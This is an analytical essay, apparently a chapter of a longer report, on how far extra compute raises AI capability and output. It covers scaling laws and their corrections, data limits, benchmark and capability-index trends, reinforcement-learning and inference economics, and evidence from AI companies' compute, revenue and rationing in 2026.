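Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes C ≈ 6ND FLOP of compute. When the model reads a token, it uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice that, or another 4 FLOP per weight.

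For a fixed C, a larger model has to learn from less text. Raising N by 1 per cent lowers the size term by about α per cent, and raising D by 1 per cent lowers the data term by about β per cent. Both cost 1 per cent more compute, so the best split is the one at which both save the same amount of error:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Together with C = 6ND, this gives the best size and the best amount of text for any budget:

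N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

With these values, the size term and the data term both fall in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), and so does their sum, the reducible error. The published exponents are α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which makes the combined exponent about 0.154. Doubling compute therefore removes about 10 per cent of the reducible error, since 2^−0.154 is about 0.90. A tenfold increase removes about 30 per cent, and halving the error takes about 90 times the compute.

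### Corrections to the law

Kaplan and colleagues (2020) had recommended using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and text should each grow roughly 3.2 times. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0. Two developers with equal numbers of chips can therefore end up with quite different models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching from the older recipe to the newer one was equivalent to multiplying compute by a factor ranging from 1.75 for small models to 4 for the largest.

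Much of the disagreement came from training settings. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) found that the older experiments used a warm-up period that was too long for small models, which made those models seem to need more text than they did. When the researchers matched the warm-up to each model's size and tuned other settings separately, their results agreed closely with those of Hoffmann and colleagues.

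The newer law had errors of its own. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from a published chart and repeated the fit. The original fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding β to 0.28 made the predictions worse. The faulty fit implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20. The corrected fit implies about 20, and also implies that compute is slightly more productive than the faulty fit had suggested.

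| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| α, the size exponent | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| β, the data exponent | 0.28 | 0.366 |
| Reducible error removed by doubling compute | 10% | 12% |
| Reducible error removed by tenfold compute | 30% | 34% |
| Compute needed to halve reducible error | 91 times | 49 times |

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that different ways of counting the models' parameters gave totals that differed by up to 15 per cent, but the choice of count hardly changed the main results.

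Only a small part of the loss is reducible. At Chinchilla's compute, the corrected fit gives a loss of about 1.97, of which 1.82 is irreducible. Ten times the compute would lower the loss to about 1.92. The geometric average of the probability the model gives to the correct next token would rise from 13.9 to 14.6 per cent, and no model could exceed about 16.2 per cent.

The law also assumes that developers want the lowest loss for a given training budget. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that many deliberately train a small model on far more text than the 20-to-1 rule recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run. If a developer kept the model at Chinchilla's size and used ten times the compute to train it on new text, the corrected fit predicts a 28 per cent cut in reducible error instead of 34.

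The largest training runs now use at least 170 times as much compute as Chinchilla did, so applying the Chinchilla scaling law to them means extrapolating far beyond the data behind it. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at large scale, and they saw signs that the best model size grows more slowly at high compute than their formula implies.

### What happens when text runs short

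If model size and training data grow in proportion, using ten times the compute takes about three times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with one trillion parameters would need 21 trillion tokens, and that one with ten trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens and roughly 130 times the compute of a 10²⁶ FLOP run.

If a developer starts from a balanced model and cannot find any more text, all extra compute goes into making the model larger, and the data term does not change. On the corrected fit, that term makes up about 49 per cent of the reducible error, so more chips could remove at most the other 51 per cent.

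| Increase in compute | Reducible error removed, text grows too | Reducible error removed, text fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 34% | 28% |
| 100 times | 56% | 41% |
| 1,000 times | 71% | 47% |

The first tenfold increase loses little. By the third, additional compute achieves almost nothing, and data has become the binding input.

A developer can also train a model on the same text more than once. Chinchilla's training went through its copy of Wikipedia 3.4 times, but almost all of the training runs behind the law used each text at most once, so the formula can't reliably estimate how much repetition helps. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that larger datasets help only if the data is high quality.

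Researchers disagree about whether data will soon limit AI progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists a lack of high-quality data among the possible bottlenecks and reports two opposing arguments. *Algorithmic progress in language models* argues that most algorithmic improvements have the same effect as more data, which would keep data from becoming a limit. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really better data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that filtering web text gives a one-time gain, but that developers may be able to keep producing data for post-training, partly with AI's help. On either account, a developer that runs out of good text has to spend money on something besides chips.

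### From prediction error to test scores

The loss is an average over every token, including many that matter little for any task. Tests measure whether the model gets a whole answer right, and small improvements in the model can raise test scores a lot. Suppose a calculation has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time finishes correctly in 36 per cent of cases. At 98 per cent a step, it succeeds in 67 per cent of cases. At 99.5 per cent, it succeeds in 90 per cent, and there is little left to gain.

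Test scores tend to follow an S-curve as training compute grows. They stay low while the task is too hard, climb steeply, and then flatten near the top. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) fits such curves to the scores of about 7,000 models on six benchmarks. Models with equal pre-training compute vary widely, so the paper estimates the score that only the best 2 per cent exceed at each level of compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP, that score was 83 per cent on a test of following instructions, 54 per cent on the hardest competition mathematics in the set and 42 per cent on graduate-level science questions.

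On four of the six benchmarks, an S-curve fitted to older models described newer ones well. On mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the curve at the same pre-training compute, so something else was improving them. Knowing a model's pre-training compute improved the forecasts only moderately compared with a flat line that ignored compute. The share of newer models that fell below the line differed from the intended share by an average of 3.6 percentage points with the flat line and 2.2 with the S-curve.

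Zhang and colleagues found that the best achievable scores rose much more consistently with compute after post-training than before it, when larger models often scored lower than smaller ones. Pre-trained models were already close to their best scores on tests of knowledge, but far below them on mathematics and instruction-following.

Different skills also improve at different rates within a single training run. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports tests of 54 copies of the model, saved between 0.04 trillion and 4.19 trillion training tokens. Scores on every benchmark rose over the whole run, but at increasingly different rates. Code and the harder mathematics tests were still improving when gains elsewhere had become less even, although one of the mathematics results rests on only 50 questions. In response, the developers changed the mix of training data for the next stage, a change that a compute figure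 alone would not show.

### What a doubling adds to the capability index

Each benchmark is informative only on the steep part of its curve, so a long-run measure has to combine many of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The paper gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale, using the values that best explained 1,324 scores from 179 models. A model is expected to score 50 per cent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability, and each extra unit of capability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a constant. A gain that lifts a model from 50 to 73 per cent on one test would lift it from 90 to 96 per cent on an easier test with the same spread of questions, and from 2 to 5 per cent on a harder one.

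The ECI method uses no information about compute, so researchers can fairly ask how the index changes with compute. Cunningham and colleagues fitted a straight line to Epoch AI's data on many models, with the ECI plotted against the natural logarithm of training compute. The slope is about 6.5 points, so a doubling of training compute goes with a gain of about 4.5 points (6.5 × ln 2), and a tenfold increase with a gain of about 15.

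Epoch AI estimates that the best available score has risen by 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. At the fitted slope, a developer relying on compute alone would have to increase its training compute roughly tenfold every year to keep up. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, compute would add about 10.5 points a year. If they grew only as fast as the world's chip stock, at 3.3 times a year, compute would add about 8 points, and at the slower recent rate of 2.5 times, it would add about 6.

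The slope probably overstates the effect of compute itself, because it includes some of the effect of other differences between the models in the regression. Models with more compute also tend to be newer and to come from richer companies with better algorithms, better data and more post-training. Zhang and colleagues' rising curve for mathematics is direct evidence that later models do better at equal pre-training compute.

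A simple case shows how large the error could be. Suppose that each year every developer increases compute fivefold and algorithmic efficiency triples, and that capability depends only on effective compute. Compute then rises by 1.6 natural-log units a year and effective compute by 2.7, so a line fitted against compute alone would be about 1.7 times too steep. Correcting for that would cut the estimated gain per doubling of compute from 4.5 points to about 2.7. The real error should be smaller, because some developers use far more compute than others at any one time, which helps to separate the effect of compute from that of date.

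The frontier's growth provides a rough check on the fitted slope. If fivefold annual growth in compute and threefold annual growth in efficiency both raised the index at that slope, it would rise by about 17.6 points a year. The actual rise of 14 to 15 points fits a slope nearer 5.4, or about 3.7 points per doubling, but the growth rates are uncertain, especially for models released since 2024. Random errors in the compute estimates for individual models also make the fitted line too flat, which would mean the true slope is steeper than the fitted one. A range of about 3 to 4.5 points per doubling seems reasonable, though nobody has settled the question by training frontier models with the same methods and data quality at several levels of compute.

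### Returns to compute in reinforcement learning

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that improvements increasingly come from post-training, the training done after pre-training, though larger pre-training runs continue to help. Reinforcement learning (RL) is the stage that has grown fastest. In RL, a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

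Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring the returns. They fitted this formula to the share of problems a model solves:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the success rate before RL, C is RL compute, A is the ceiling that the success rate approaches, C_mid is the compute that achieves half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. (A and B are not the constants in the pre-training law.) If B is 1, doubling compute from C_mid takes the model from 50 to 67 per cent of the possible gain, but doubling it from 16 times C_mid takes the model only from 94 to 97 per cent.

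The formula made good predictions within the range the researchers tested. Fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a training run on mathematics problems, it closely forecast the results up to 100,000. The researchers also found that the ceiling depends on the training method. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. If the fitted curve is right, the old method would not have reached 0.61 with any amount of compute.

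*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares this S-curve with a simpler law under which every doubling of RL compute improves performance by the same amount. Both fit the observed results almost perfectly, because most training runs stop long before the plateau. In mathematics, their forecasts were reliable up to about twice the compute used to fit them, and in coding and planning they were less reliable. The two laws predict different results for a hundredfold increase in compute, and the observed results give little basis for choosing between them.

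Developers of leading models may know more than they publish. Cunningham and colleagues note that scaling laws for RL remain largely unpublished. A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish Khatri and colleagues' 100,000 GPU-hour run in one hour, and the largest developers have clusters of that size.

RL compute has also been growing from a low base. OpenAI increased it more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3, according to Khatri and colleagues. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only 3.75 per cent as much compute for RL as for pre-training. Starting from that share, a tenfold rise in RL compute adds about a third to the whole training budget, and a second tenfold rise multiplies the budget by about three and a half. The early gains therefore took few extra chips, but later gains of the same proportion will take many more.

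RL works better on a stronger starting model, so it doesn't simply replace pre-training. An updated version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that in Khatri and colleagues' experiments, a larger model needed only a sixth of the RL compute to match a smaller one. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested different ways of dividing fixed compute budgets between pre-training and RL. For small budgets, putting nearly all the compute into pre-training worked best. The best share for RL rose as the budget grew, a sign of diminishing returns to further pre-training.

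In those experiments, RL mainly improved reliability. The models' success rate on a single attempt kept rising, but for larger models the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would succeed stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. More pre-training could do better on that second measure. RL compute may therefore be better at making a model do consistently what it could already do sometimes than at extending the range of problems it can solve.

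### The dispute over diminishing returns

Sam Altman wrote in a February 2025 blog post that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. The ECI slope has the same form, since each equal gain requires multiplying compute by the same factor. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Scaling Paradox* that such returns make scaling a very costly way to improve AI. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points to its score. At constant chip prices, the first 15 points cost an extra $900 million, the next 15 cost $9 billion, and the 15 after that cost $90 billion.

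Cheaper computation eases this only slowly. If computation per dollar keeps rising at the rate it did between Nvidia's 2016 and 2022 flagship chips, a fixed budget will buy ten times as much compute in about five years, while frontier models have been gaining 15 points in about one year.

Altman replies in the same post that the economic value of intelligence rises far faster than intelligence itself. He has an obvious interest in investors believing this, but some technical evidence supports it. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. Each time the score rose by a fixed amount, task length was multiplied by about the same factor. They estimate that a year of frontier progress made the tasks models can complete about 7.6 times as long.

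The fitted ECI slope implies that a tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, or about a year of progress. That would make the tasks AI can complete nearly eight times as long, so the returns to compute, measured in task length, would hardly diminish. But if a tenfold increase adds only 9 points, those tasks would become only about 3.5 times as long.

Much of the disagreement is about units. At a score of 150, the elasticity of the ECI with respect to training compute is about 0.04, which makes extra compute look almost useless. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the ECI, which makes the elasticity 6.5. Both figures come from the same models and the same straight line between the ECI and the logarithm of compute. Because the index has no natural zero, neither elasticity shows whether a training run is worth its price. That depends on how much people will pay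 for the harder tasks the new model can do.

The economic evidence is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, and that the value consumers get from chatbots appears to be much larger than that revenue. They also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Firms adopt new technology slowly, so the survey may reflect past use more than the value of better models. But the companies paying for larger training runs still rely mostly on outside investment, so for now their investors bear the risk that the next 15 points will be worth less than they cost.

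## How much work extra chips do once a model is trained

After training, a developer can load the finished model onto every chip it owns. The claim that more chips produce more AI comes closest to being literally true at this stage, since twice as many chips can run twice as many copies. How much work the extra copies do depends on how efficiently the model runs and on whether customers have tasks for them.

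### From calculation to tokens

As in training, a language model uses about 2 FLOP per parameter to read a token, and the same to write one. Models called mixtures of experts use only some of their parameters for each token, so the count includes only those active parameters.

Before a chip can do this arithmetic, it has to fetch the parameters from memory, which often takes longer. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, in which a model uses all its parameters and runs on a single chip with short texts:

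time per token = the larger of (p × N) / M and (2 × N × b) / F

- N is the number of parameters.
- p is the number of bytes that store each parameter.
- M is the chip's memory bandwidth, the number of bytes it can fetch per second.
- b is the batch size, the number of users the chip serves at once.
- F is the chip's speed in FLOP per second.

The batch size affects only the arithmetic, because the chip can fetch each parameter once and use it for every user in the batch.

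Take Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters stored in 2 bytes each, and an H100, which fetches 3.3 trillion bytes and does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Fetching all the parameters takes about 42 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one user takes about 0.14. With a single user, the chip would write about 24 tokens a second and leave its arithmetic units idle more than 99 per cent of the time. With about 300 users, fetching and arithmetic take equally long. Each user still gets 24 tokens a second, but the chip now writes about 7,100. Beyond that point, every extra user slows the others down and the total stays the same. (An H100's memory is too small for this model, so operators spread it over several chips. Each user's text then appears faster, but the ideal total per chip doesn't change.)

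Real systems fall well short of this. Erdil assumes that an H100 can sustain at most 70 per cent of its rated speed, or 5,000 tokens a second here. Chips also spend time storing and fetching each user's text and waiting for one another, and customers who want quick answers need smaller batches. In Erdil's fuller model, chips generating text reach about 17 per cent of the sustainable maximum, or roughly 850 tokens a second. Utilisation is higher when chips read a prompt, probably 50 per cent or more, because they can process many of its tokens at once.

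| Llama 3 70B, writing text | One H100 | One million H100s |
|---|---|---|
| At rated speed | 7,100 tokens a second | 7.1 billion tokens a second |
| At 70 per cent of rated speed | 5,000 | 5 billion |
| At 17 per cent of that | 850 | 850 million |

A million H100s kept busy all day would generate about 73 trillion tokens, or about 9,000 for every person on Earth. Two million would generate twice as many if there were twice as many users to fill the batches. Without the extra users, the batches would shrink, and the second million chips would mostly make answers arrive sooner.

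Tests suggest that the elasticity is a little below one when chips are linked into a single system. In April 2026 Nvidia published results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark of chip performance. A system of 288 chips ran the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 at 2.49 million tokens a second, or about 8,700 per chip. A single rack had the best result per chip on the same test, about 9,800. On a test with stricter limits on response time, the larger system's output per chip was a third lower, though differences in tuning may explain part of that. Operators can avoid most of the loss by running separate copies of the model that never need to communicate.

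### More tokens from the same chips

A model with half as many active parameters generates about twice as many tokens at the same utilisation. If the owner of those million H100s replaced Llama 3 70B with a model that had 35 billion active parameters, daily output would rise to about 147 trillion tokens without any new chips.

The differences between real models can be much larger. In the April tests, the same type of chip produced 9,821 tokens a second with DeepSeek-R1 and 271 with Llama 3.1 405B, a 36-fold gap. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters but activates only about 37 billion for each token, whereas Llama uses all 405 billion. That accounts for a factor of about 11. The rest probably comes from differences in how the models use memory and how much engineers have tuned each one. R1 is also at least as capable as Llama. DeepSeek built it on its V3 model, which Epoch AI describes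 as matching or exceeding Llama 3 405B with about a tenth of the training compute. But R1 writes out its reasoning, so the gap in finished answers is smaller. If R1 used ten times as many tokens per answer as Llama, each chip would produce 3.6 times as many answers with R1 as with Llama.

Software can also raise the output of machines customers already own. Between two rounds of MLPerf six months apart, engineers raised DeepSeek-R1's output on Nvidia's GB300 system from 2,907 to 8,064 tokens a second per chip in the test with response-time limits. An owner would have had to buy almost 180 per cent more chips to get the same increase from hardware. Without those limits, output rose 68 per cent, still more than the 45 per cent gain from moving from the GB200 to the GB300 in Nvidia's earlier tests. Such gains shrink as software matures. The corresponding gain on the older Llama 3.1 405B was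 only 21 per cent.

Some of the improvement comes from using arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle. The Decoder explains that when batches are small, a chip can use its spare capacity to generate several tokens at once. Erdil analyses a related method, in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. He estimates that, at a fixed cost per token, this doubles the speed at which Llama 3.1 405B answers each user.

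The volume of AI work is therefore the number of chips multiplied by the output per chip, which has been changing fast. This rules out the simplest version of the strong claim, that counting chips is enough to measure how much AI there is. Better software and more efficient models also make each additional chip more productive, because they can be used on new chips as well as old ones.

### Spending more compute on one problem

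Extra inference compute can also make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer or make several attempts at the same problem. The s1 experiments, mentioned earlier, tested longer reasoning by making the model continue when it was about to finish. This raised its score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 50 to 57 per cent, or two more questions out of 30. The gains levelled off after about six of these extensions.

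The chip time needed for reasoning also grows faster than the number of tokens. The chip has to keep the whole text in memory and read it for each new token, so fewer users fit in a batch when texts are long. Even a company with unlimited chips couldn't make one line of reasoning arbitrarily fast, because each token depends on the ones before it and communication between chips takes time. Erdil estimates that Llama 3 70B reaches its top speed of 189 tokens a second on 24 H100s, and that more chips would slow it down. At that speed, a million tokens of reasoning takes about an hour and a half.

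Parallel attempts don't have this limit, because each attempt can run on its own chips. If a model solves a problem with probability q on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)^k. Suppose a company has 100 problems. The model's chance of solving a problem on each attempt is 50 per cent for 40 of them, 5 per cent for another 30, and zero for the last 30.

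| Attempts per problem | Expected number solved at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 52 |
| 100 | 70 |
| 1,000 | 70 |

The first tenfold increase in compute more than doubles the number of problems solved, and the last adds none, because the model can't solve the ones that remain. The company also needs a way to recognise a correct answer. Software tests can do that for some programming tasks, but in a field where answers are hard to check, the right one may go unnoticed among 99 wrong ones. Choosing the most common answer helps only where the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

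If the company has plenty of other problems of the same kind, it does better to use the extra chips on those. With ten times the compute, it would solve about 215 of 1,000 problems by trying each once, compared with 52 of 100 by trying each ten times. Repeated attempts make sense when one problem is worth far more than the others, as an important scientific question might be. Buying chips after training therefore increases what a model can do, but using them for repeated attempts means solving far fewer problems in total, and the gain stops at problems the model can't solve.

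### "Compute equals revenues"

Jensen Huang used his slogan in reply to a question about whether his customers could afford to keep buying. On Nvidia's earnings call of 25 February 2026, an analyst pointed out that the big cloud companies were spending close to $700 billion a year, which was putting pressure on their cash flow. Huang said he was confident that the cash flow would grow. He reasoned that "Without compute, there's no way to generate tokens", and that without tokens there is no way to grow revenues (transcript, *NVDA Q4 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026).

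This argument shows that revenue requires compute, but not that adding compute is enough to raise revenue. The word "equals" implies that it is enough, and a customer deciding whether to buy more chips needs to know whether that's true. The translation office needed chips too, but extra ones added nothing once its checkers were busy. Huang supplied the missing premise when he said that agents had become useful enough for cloud companies to sell tokens at a profit. If he is right, more chips bring in more revenue for as long as customers want more tokens at a profitable price.

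Huang gave a fuller version at Nvidia's developer conference in March (transcript in Nvidia, 2026). He described data centres as token factories with a fixed supply of electricity. Owners can divide the power between free services, which produce more tokens but deliver them slowly, and premium services, which produce fewer but deliver them faster. His example had prices of $3, $6 and $45 per million tokens, with $150 as a possible future tier, so a chip's revenue would depend heavily on which customers it served. Huang calculated that with power split equally between four tiers, each new generation of Nvidia's systems would earn about five times as much as the one before. The calculation appears to hold token prices fixed. One company might be able to sell its extra tokens at those prices, but if every competitor installed the same machines, they would probably have to cut prices to sell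 all of theirs.

Huang also said he believed that demand for computing had risen a millionfold in two years, because each task needed about 10,000 times as much calculation and people used AI perhaps 100 times as much. He called this "the feeling that we all have". At the average growth rate since 2022, the world's chip stock would have grown about elevenfold in those two years, so customers can't have received a million times as much computing.

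### OpenAI's compute and revenue

OpenAI has published the numbers that seem to fit the slogan best. In January 2026, its chief financial officer compared the company's computing power with its annualised recurring revenue (recurring income at the current rate, scaled up to a full year) in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026).

| | Computing power | Annualised revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
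|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 gigawatts | over $20 billion | about $10.5 billion |

Friar writes that the company's ability to serve customers "directly tracks available compute", and that with more compute it would have grown faster. The match is very close, but a gigawatt measures electricity, and newer chips do more calculation with the same power, so OpenAI's compute has probably grown faster than its power supply. At Epoch AI's estimated rate of fourfold growth a year, compute would have grown about 16-fold over the two years in which revenue grew tenfold, and revenue per unit of compute would have fallen by more than a third. The total also includes chips that OpenAI used for training and research, which earn nothing until they lead to a product.

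A close match between compute and revenue would not show which one caused the other. If OpenAI arranged one gigawatt for every $10 billion of revenue it had or expected, the table would look the same even if spare chips had been sitting idle. Friar describes causation in both directions. She says compute leads to better models, which bring in customers, whose payments fund more compute, and that OpenAI commits capital in stages "against real demand signals". A much better model could also increase both compute and revenue, by attracting customers and persuading investors to pay for more chips.

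Expected revenue matters as much as current revenue, because companies have to reserve compute years ahead. OpenAI still spends more than it earns (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI shows clear compute and revenue scaling to soothe investor worries*), so investors are paying for part of its compute. Fortune (2026) reported that the big cloud companies were also borrowing to build. They had also signed about $662 billion of data-centre leases that had not yet begun, according to a Moody's report cited by Gerut (2026) in *What AI bubble?* Nvidia announced a $10 billion investment in Anthropic, which will use Nvidia's chips. If investors expect revenue to triple and it does, chips and revenue will rise together, but the chips will arrive even if revenue falls short.

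Anthropic's figures fit the slogan less well. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by early May 2026, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. Its compute is unlikely to have more than tripled in about four months, given how long new capacity takes to arrive, so its revenue per chip most likely rose a lot.

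### Rationing in 2026

Better evidence comes from companies that turned customers away. A seller with idle chips has little reason to refuse paying work, so these refusals suggest that more chips would have produced more output right away.

Anthropic, which had been limiting use at busy times, announced in May 2026 that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis built by Elon Musk's company xAI. The deal covered 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and 300 megawatts, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic said in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that this and other recent deals had allowed it to raise its limits. It doubled how much subscribers could use Claude Code, its programming tool, in any five-hour period, ended peak-hour reductions for some plans, and considerably raised the limits for businesses that connect their own software to Claude.

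Usage limits could also be a way to protect profits. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee, so a company might cap heavy users even if it had chips to spare. That could explain a general cap, but not why Anthropic tightened limits at peak hours, when a token costs no more to produce unless chips are short, or why business customers who pay for every token face limits. The timing is less clear-cut than it looks, because the new limits took effect on the day of the announcement, while the Colossus capacity was due within the month. Anthropic may have been relying on its other new capacity, or expecting the Colossus chips to arrive soon.

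One analyst told Fortune that the deal might bring SpaceX, which now owns xAI, $3 billion to $4 billion a year. That is roughly $1.60 to $2.10 per chip per hour. If the estimate is right, Anthropic expected even the last of those 220,000 chips to be worth at least that much.

Musk said that his company had already moved its training to a newer site, Colossus 2, so the deal shifted existing chips from an owner with less use for them to a company with customers waiting. This probably raised the world's output of AI work without adding any chips. The deal is strong evidence that a shortage of chips was limiting Anthropic's output in the spring of 2026, and weaker evidence that the total number of chips in the world was limiting the total amount of AI work.

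OpenAI's closure of Sora is harder to interpret. The company said in a statement to Information Age that growing demand for compute was part of the reason, and *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Heath, 2026) reported that the decision was about GPUs. OpenAI also gave up a planned $1 billion partnership with Disney. But Sora cost about $1 million a day to run, according to *OpenAI cuts Sora with $1M-a-day costs to free up resources* (Tech Newsday, 2026), and a company may close an expensive product whether or not chips are scarce.

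If Sora's entire cost went on chips at $2 an hour, it occupied about 21,000 chips. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would support about 1.4 million chips at Colossus 1's ratio of chips to power, so closing Sora freed perhaps 1.5 per cent of the total. OpenAI clearly thought it had better uses for those chips. If it could have rented as many chips as it liked at the going price, its decision on whether to keep Sora would have depended on how much the product earned.

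### Tokens and useful work

Even if chips reliably produce tokens, the tokens may not be very useful. If one model writes 5,000 tokens to reach an answer that another reaches in 500, it has produced ten times as many tokens for the same result. In the example with 100 attempts per problem, the company throws away nearly everything the model writes. Token counts therefore overstate the growth of useful work when models become wordier, and understate it when a better model solves the same task in fewer tokens.

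The survey in which most executives saw no effect of AI on productivity or employment also supports the sceptics. Gizmodo's *‘Compute Equals Revenues’* quotes Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, who said in February 2026 that the company had "not really seen enterprise AI penetrate enterprise business process". His remark carries some weight because he had good reason to say the opposite.

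Customers' willingness to pay is evidence on the other side. Businesses that buy tokens by the million can see what they are spending, and many were asking Anthropic for more than it could supply. They may be experimenting or afraid of falling behind, but revenue would be unlikely to more than triple in a few months unless many buyers found the work useful. The survey of executives covers firms in general, whereas much of the demand in early 2026 came from programmers using agents, so programmers could easily have made large gains without any visible effect in most firms. In the other firms, staff who can review AI's work, or managers willing to reorganise around it, may be scarcer than chips.

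### Whether efficiency reduces the need for chips

If software can nearly triple a chip's output in six months, customers might buy fewer chips. Many commentators predicted this in early 2025, after DeepSeek trained a leading model cheaply. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, instead cited the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently makes it so much cheaper to use that total consumption rises.

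Whether this happens depends on how much more people buy when prices fall. Suppose a new method halves the number of chips needed per token, so the price of a token also halves.

| Rise in tokens bought for each 1 per cent fall in price | Tokens bought | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per cent | 1.4 times as many | 0.7 times as many |
| 1 per cent | 2 times | unchanged |
| 1.5 per cent | 2.8 times | 1.4 times |

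Epoch AI argues in an essay that demand will respond strongly to cheaper AI, although it rejects the Jevons paradox as proof. Most studies of modern energy use find that greater efficiency reduces total consumption, and better fuel economy in cars has mostly saved drivers money. Epoch AI argues that the response depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between AI and other goods, including human labour, when relative prices change. If it is above one, cheaper AI takes a larger share of total spending.

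The essay gives two reasons to expect that. Better algorithms raise the performance a developer can expect from a large training run, which makes such runs more attractive. Cheaper AI can also replace other inputs, such as labour, that cost far more. In the United States, wages and other pay come to about 60 per cent of national income, while spending on computing hardware is about 0.6 per cent. Epoch AI argues that if AI could do every job, the share spent on compute might eventually match the share businesses now spend on labour, a hundredfold increase.

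The history of computing partly supports both sides. The cost of a calculation fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1 per cent of GDP in 2000, then shrank relative to the economy even though computers kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI suggests that buyers already had most of what they wanted, just as few people need a second mobile phone. AI could follow the same path if it stays at roughly the level of a good chatbot, because once everyone has one, a more efficient model would mainly reduce the number of chips needed.

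Epoch AI argues that AI has not reached this stage, pointing out that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving rapidly. It says this directly contradicts the idea that better algorithms reduce spending. But this correlation doesn't establish cause, and neither does the one between OpenAI's compute and revenue. Spending might have risen because models became more capable, and it might have risen even more if each model had needed more chips.

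The rise in H100 rents is more direct evidence about 2026. Rents rose even though software was getting more tokens from each machine and newer chips were arriving in large numbers, so demand must have grown faster than efficiency and new supply combined. Because some of that demand came from agents that could do work earlier models couldn't, we can't tell from rents how many more tokens customers would buy if the same models became cheaper.

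## How much of past progress came from compute

Leading models improved while developers were buying more chips, inventing better methods and gathering better data. Nobody can rerun those years with fewer chips, so researchers have to infer what the chips contributed. Most use a version of growth accounting, which economists use to explain why a country's output rises.

### Compute and the remainder

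Economists estimate how much extra output a country's added workers and machines should have produced, and attribute any further growth to better technology. They call this remainder the Solow residual. Researchers apply the same method to AI, with training compute in place of workers and machines. They estimate how much of the improvement in models' scores came from extra compute, and call the rest algorithmic progress.

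Suppose capability depends only on effective compute (training compute, T, times algorithmic efficiency, A), and each unit of its natural logarithm adds s points to the score. Then:

yearly rise in score = s × ln(growth in T) + s × ln(growth in A)

Researchers can observe the rise in score and estimate the growth in T, but nobody measures A directly, so they solve the equation for it. Their estimate of A therefore includes everything missing from the compute count, such as better data and post-training, as well as any error in the count. If a developer used twice as much compute as outsiders believed, researchers would attribute the effect of the extra compute to better algorithms.

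### The sum in index points

Cunningham and colleagues fitted a slope of 6.5 ECI points. At that slope, fivefold annual growth in compute adds about 10.5 points a year and threefold growth in efficiency adds about 7, so compute accounts for 59 per cent of the predicted gain. But the predicted total of 17.6 points a year is well above the actual rise of 14 to 15 a year since 2024.

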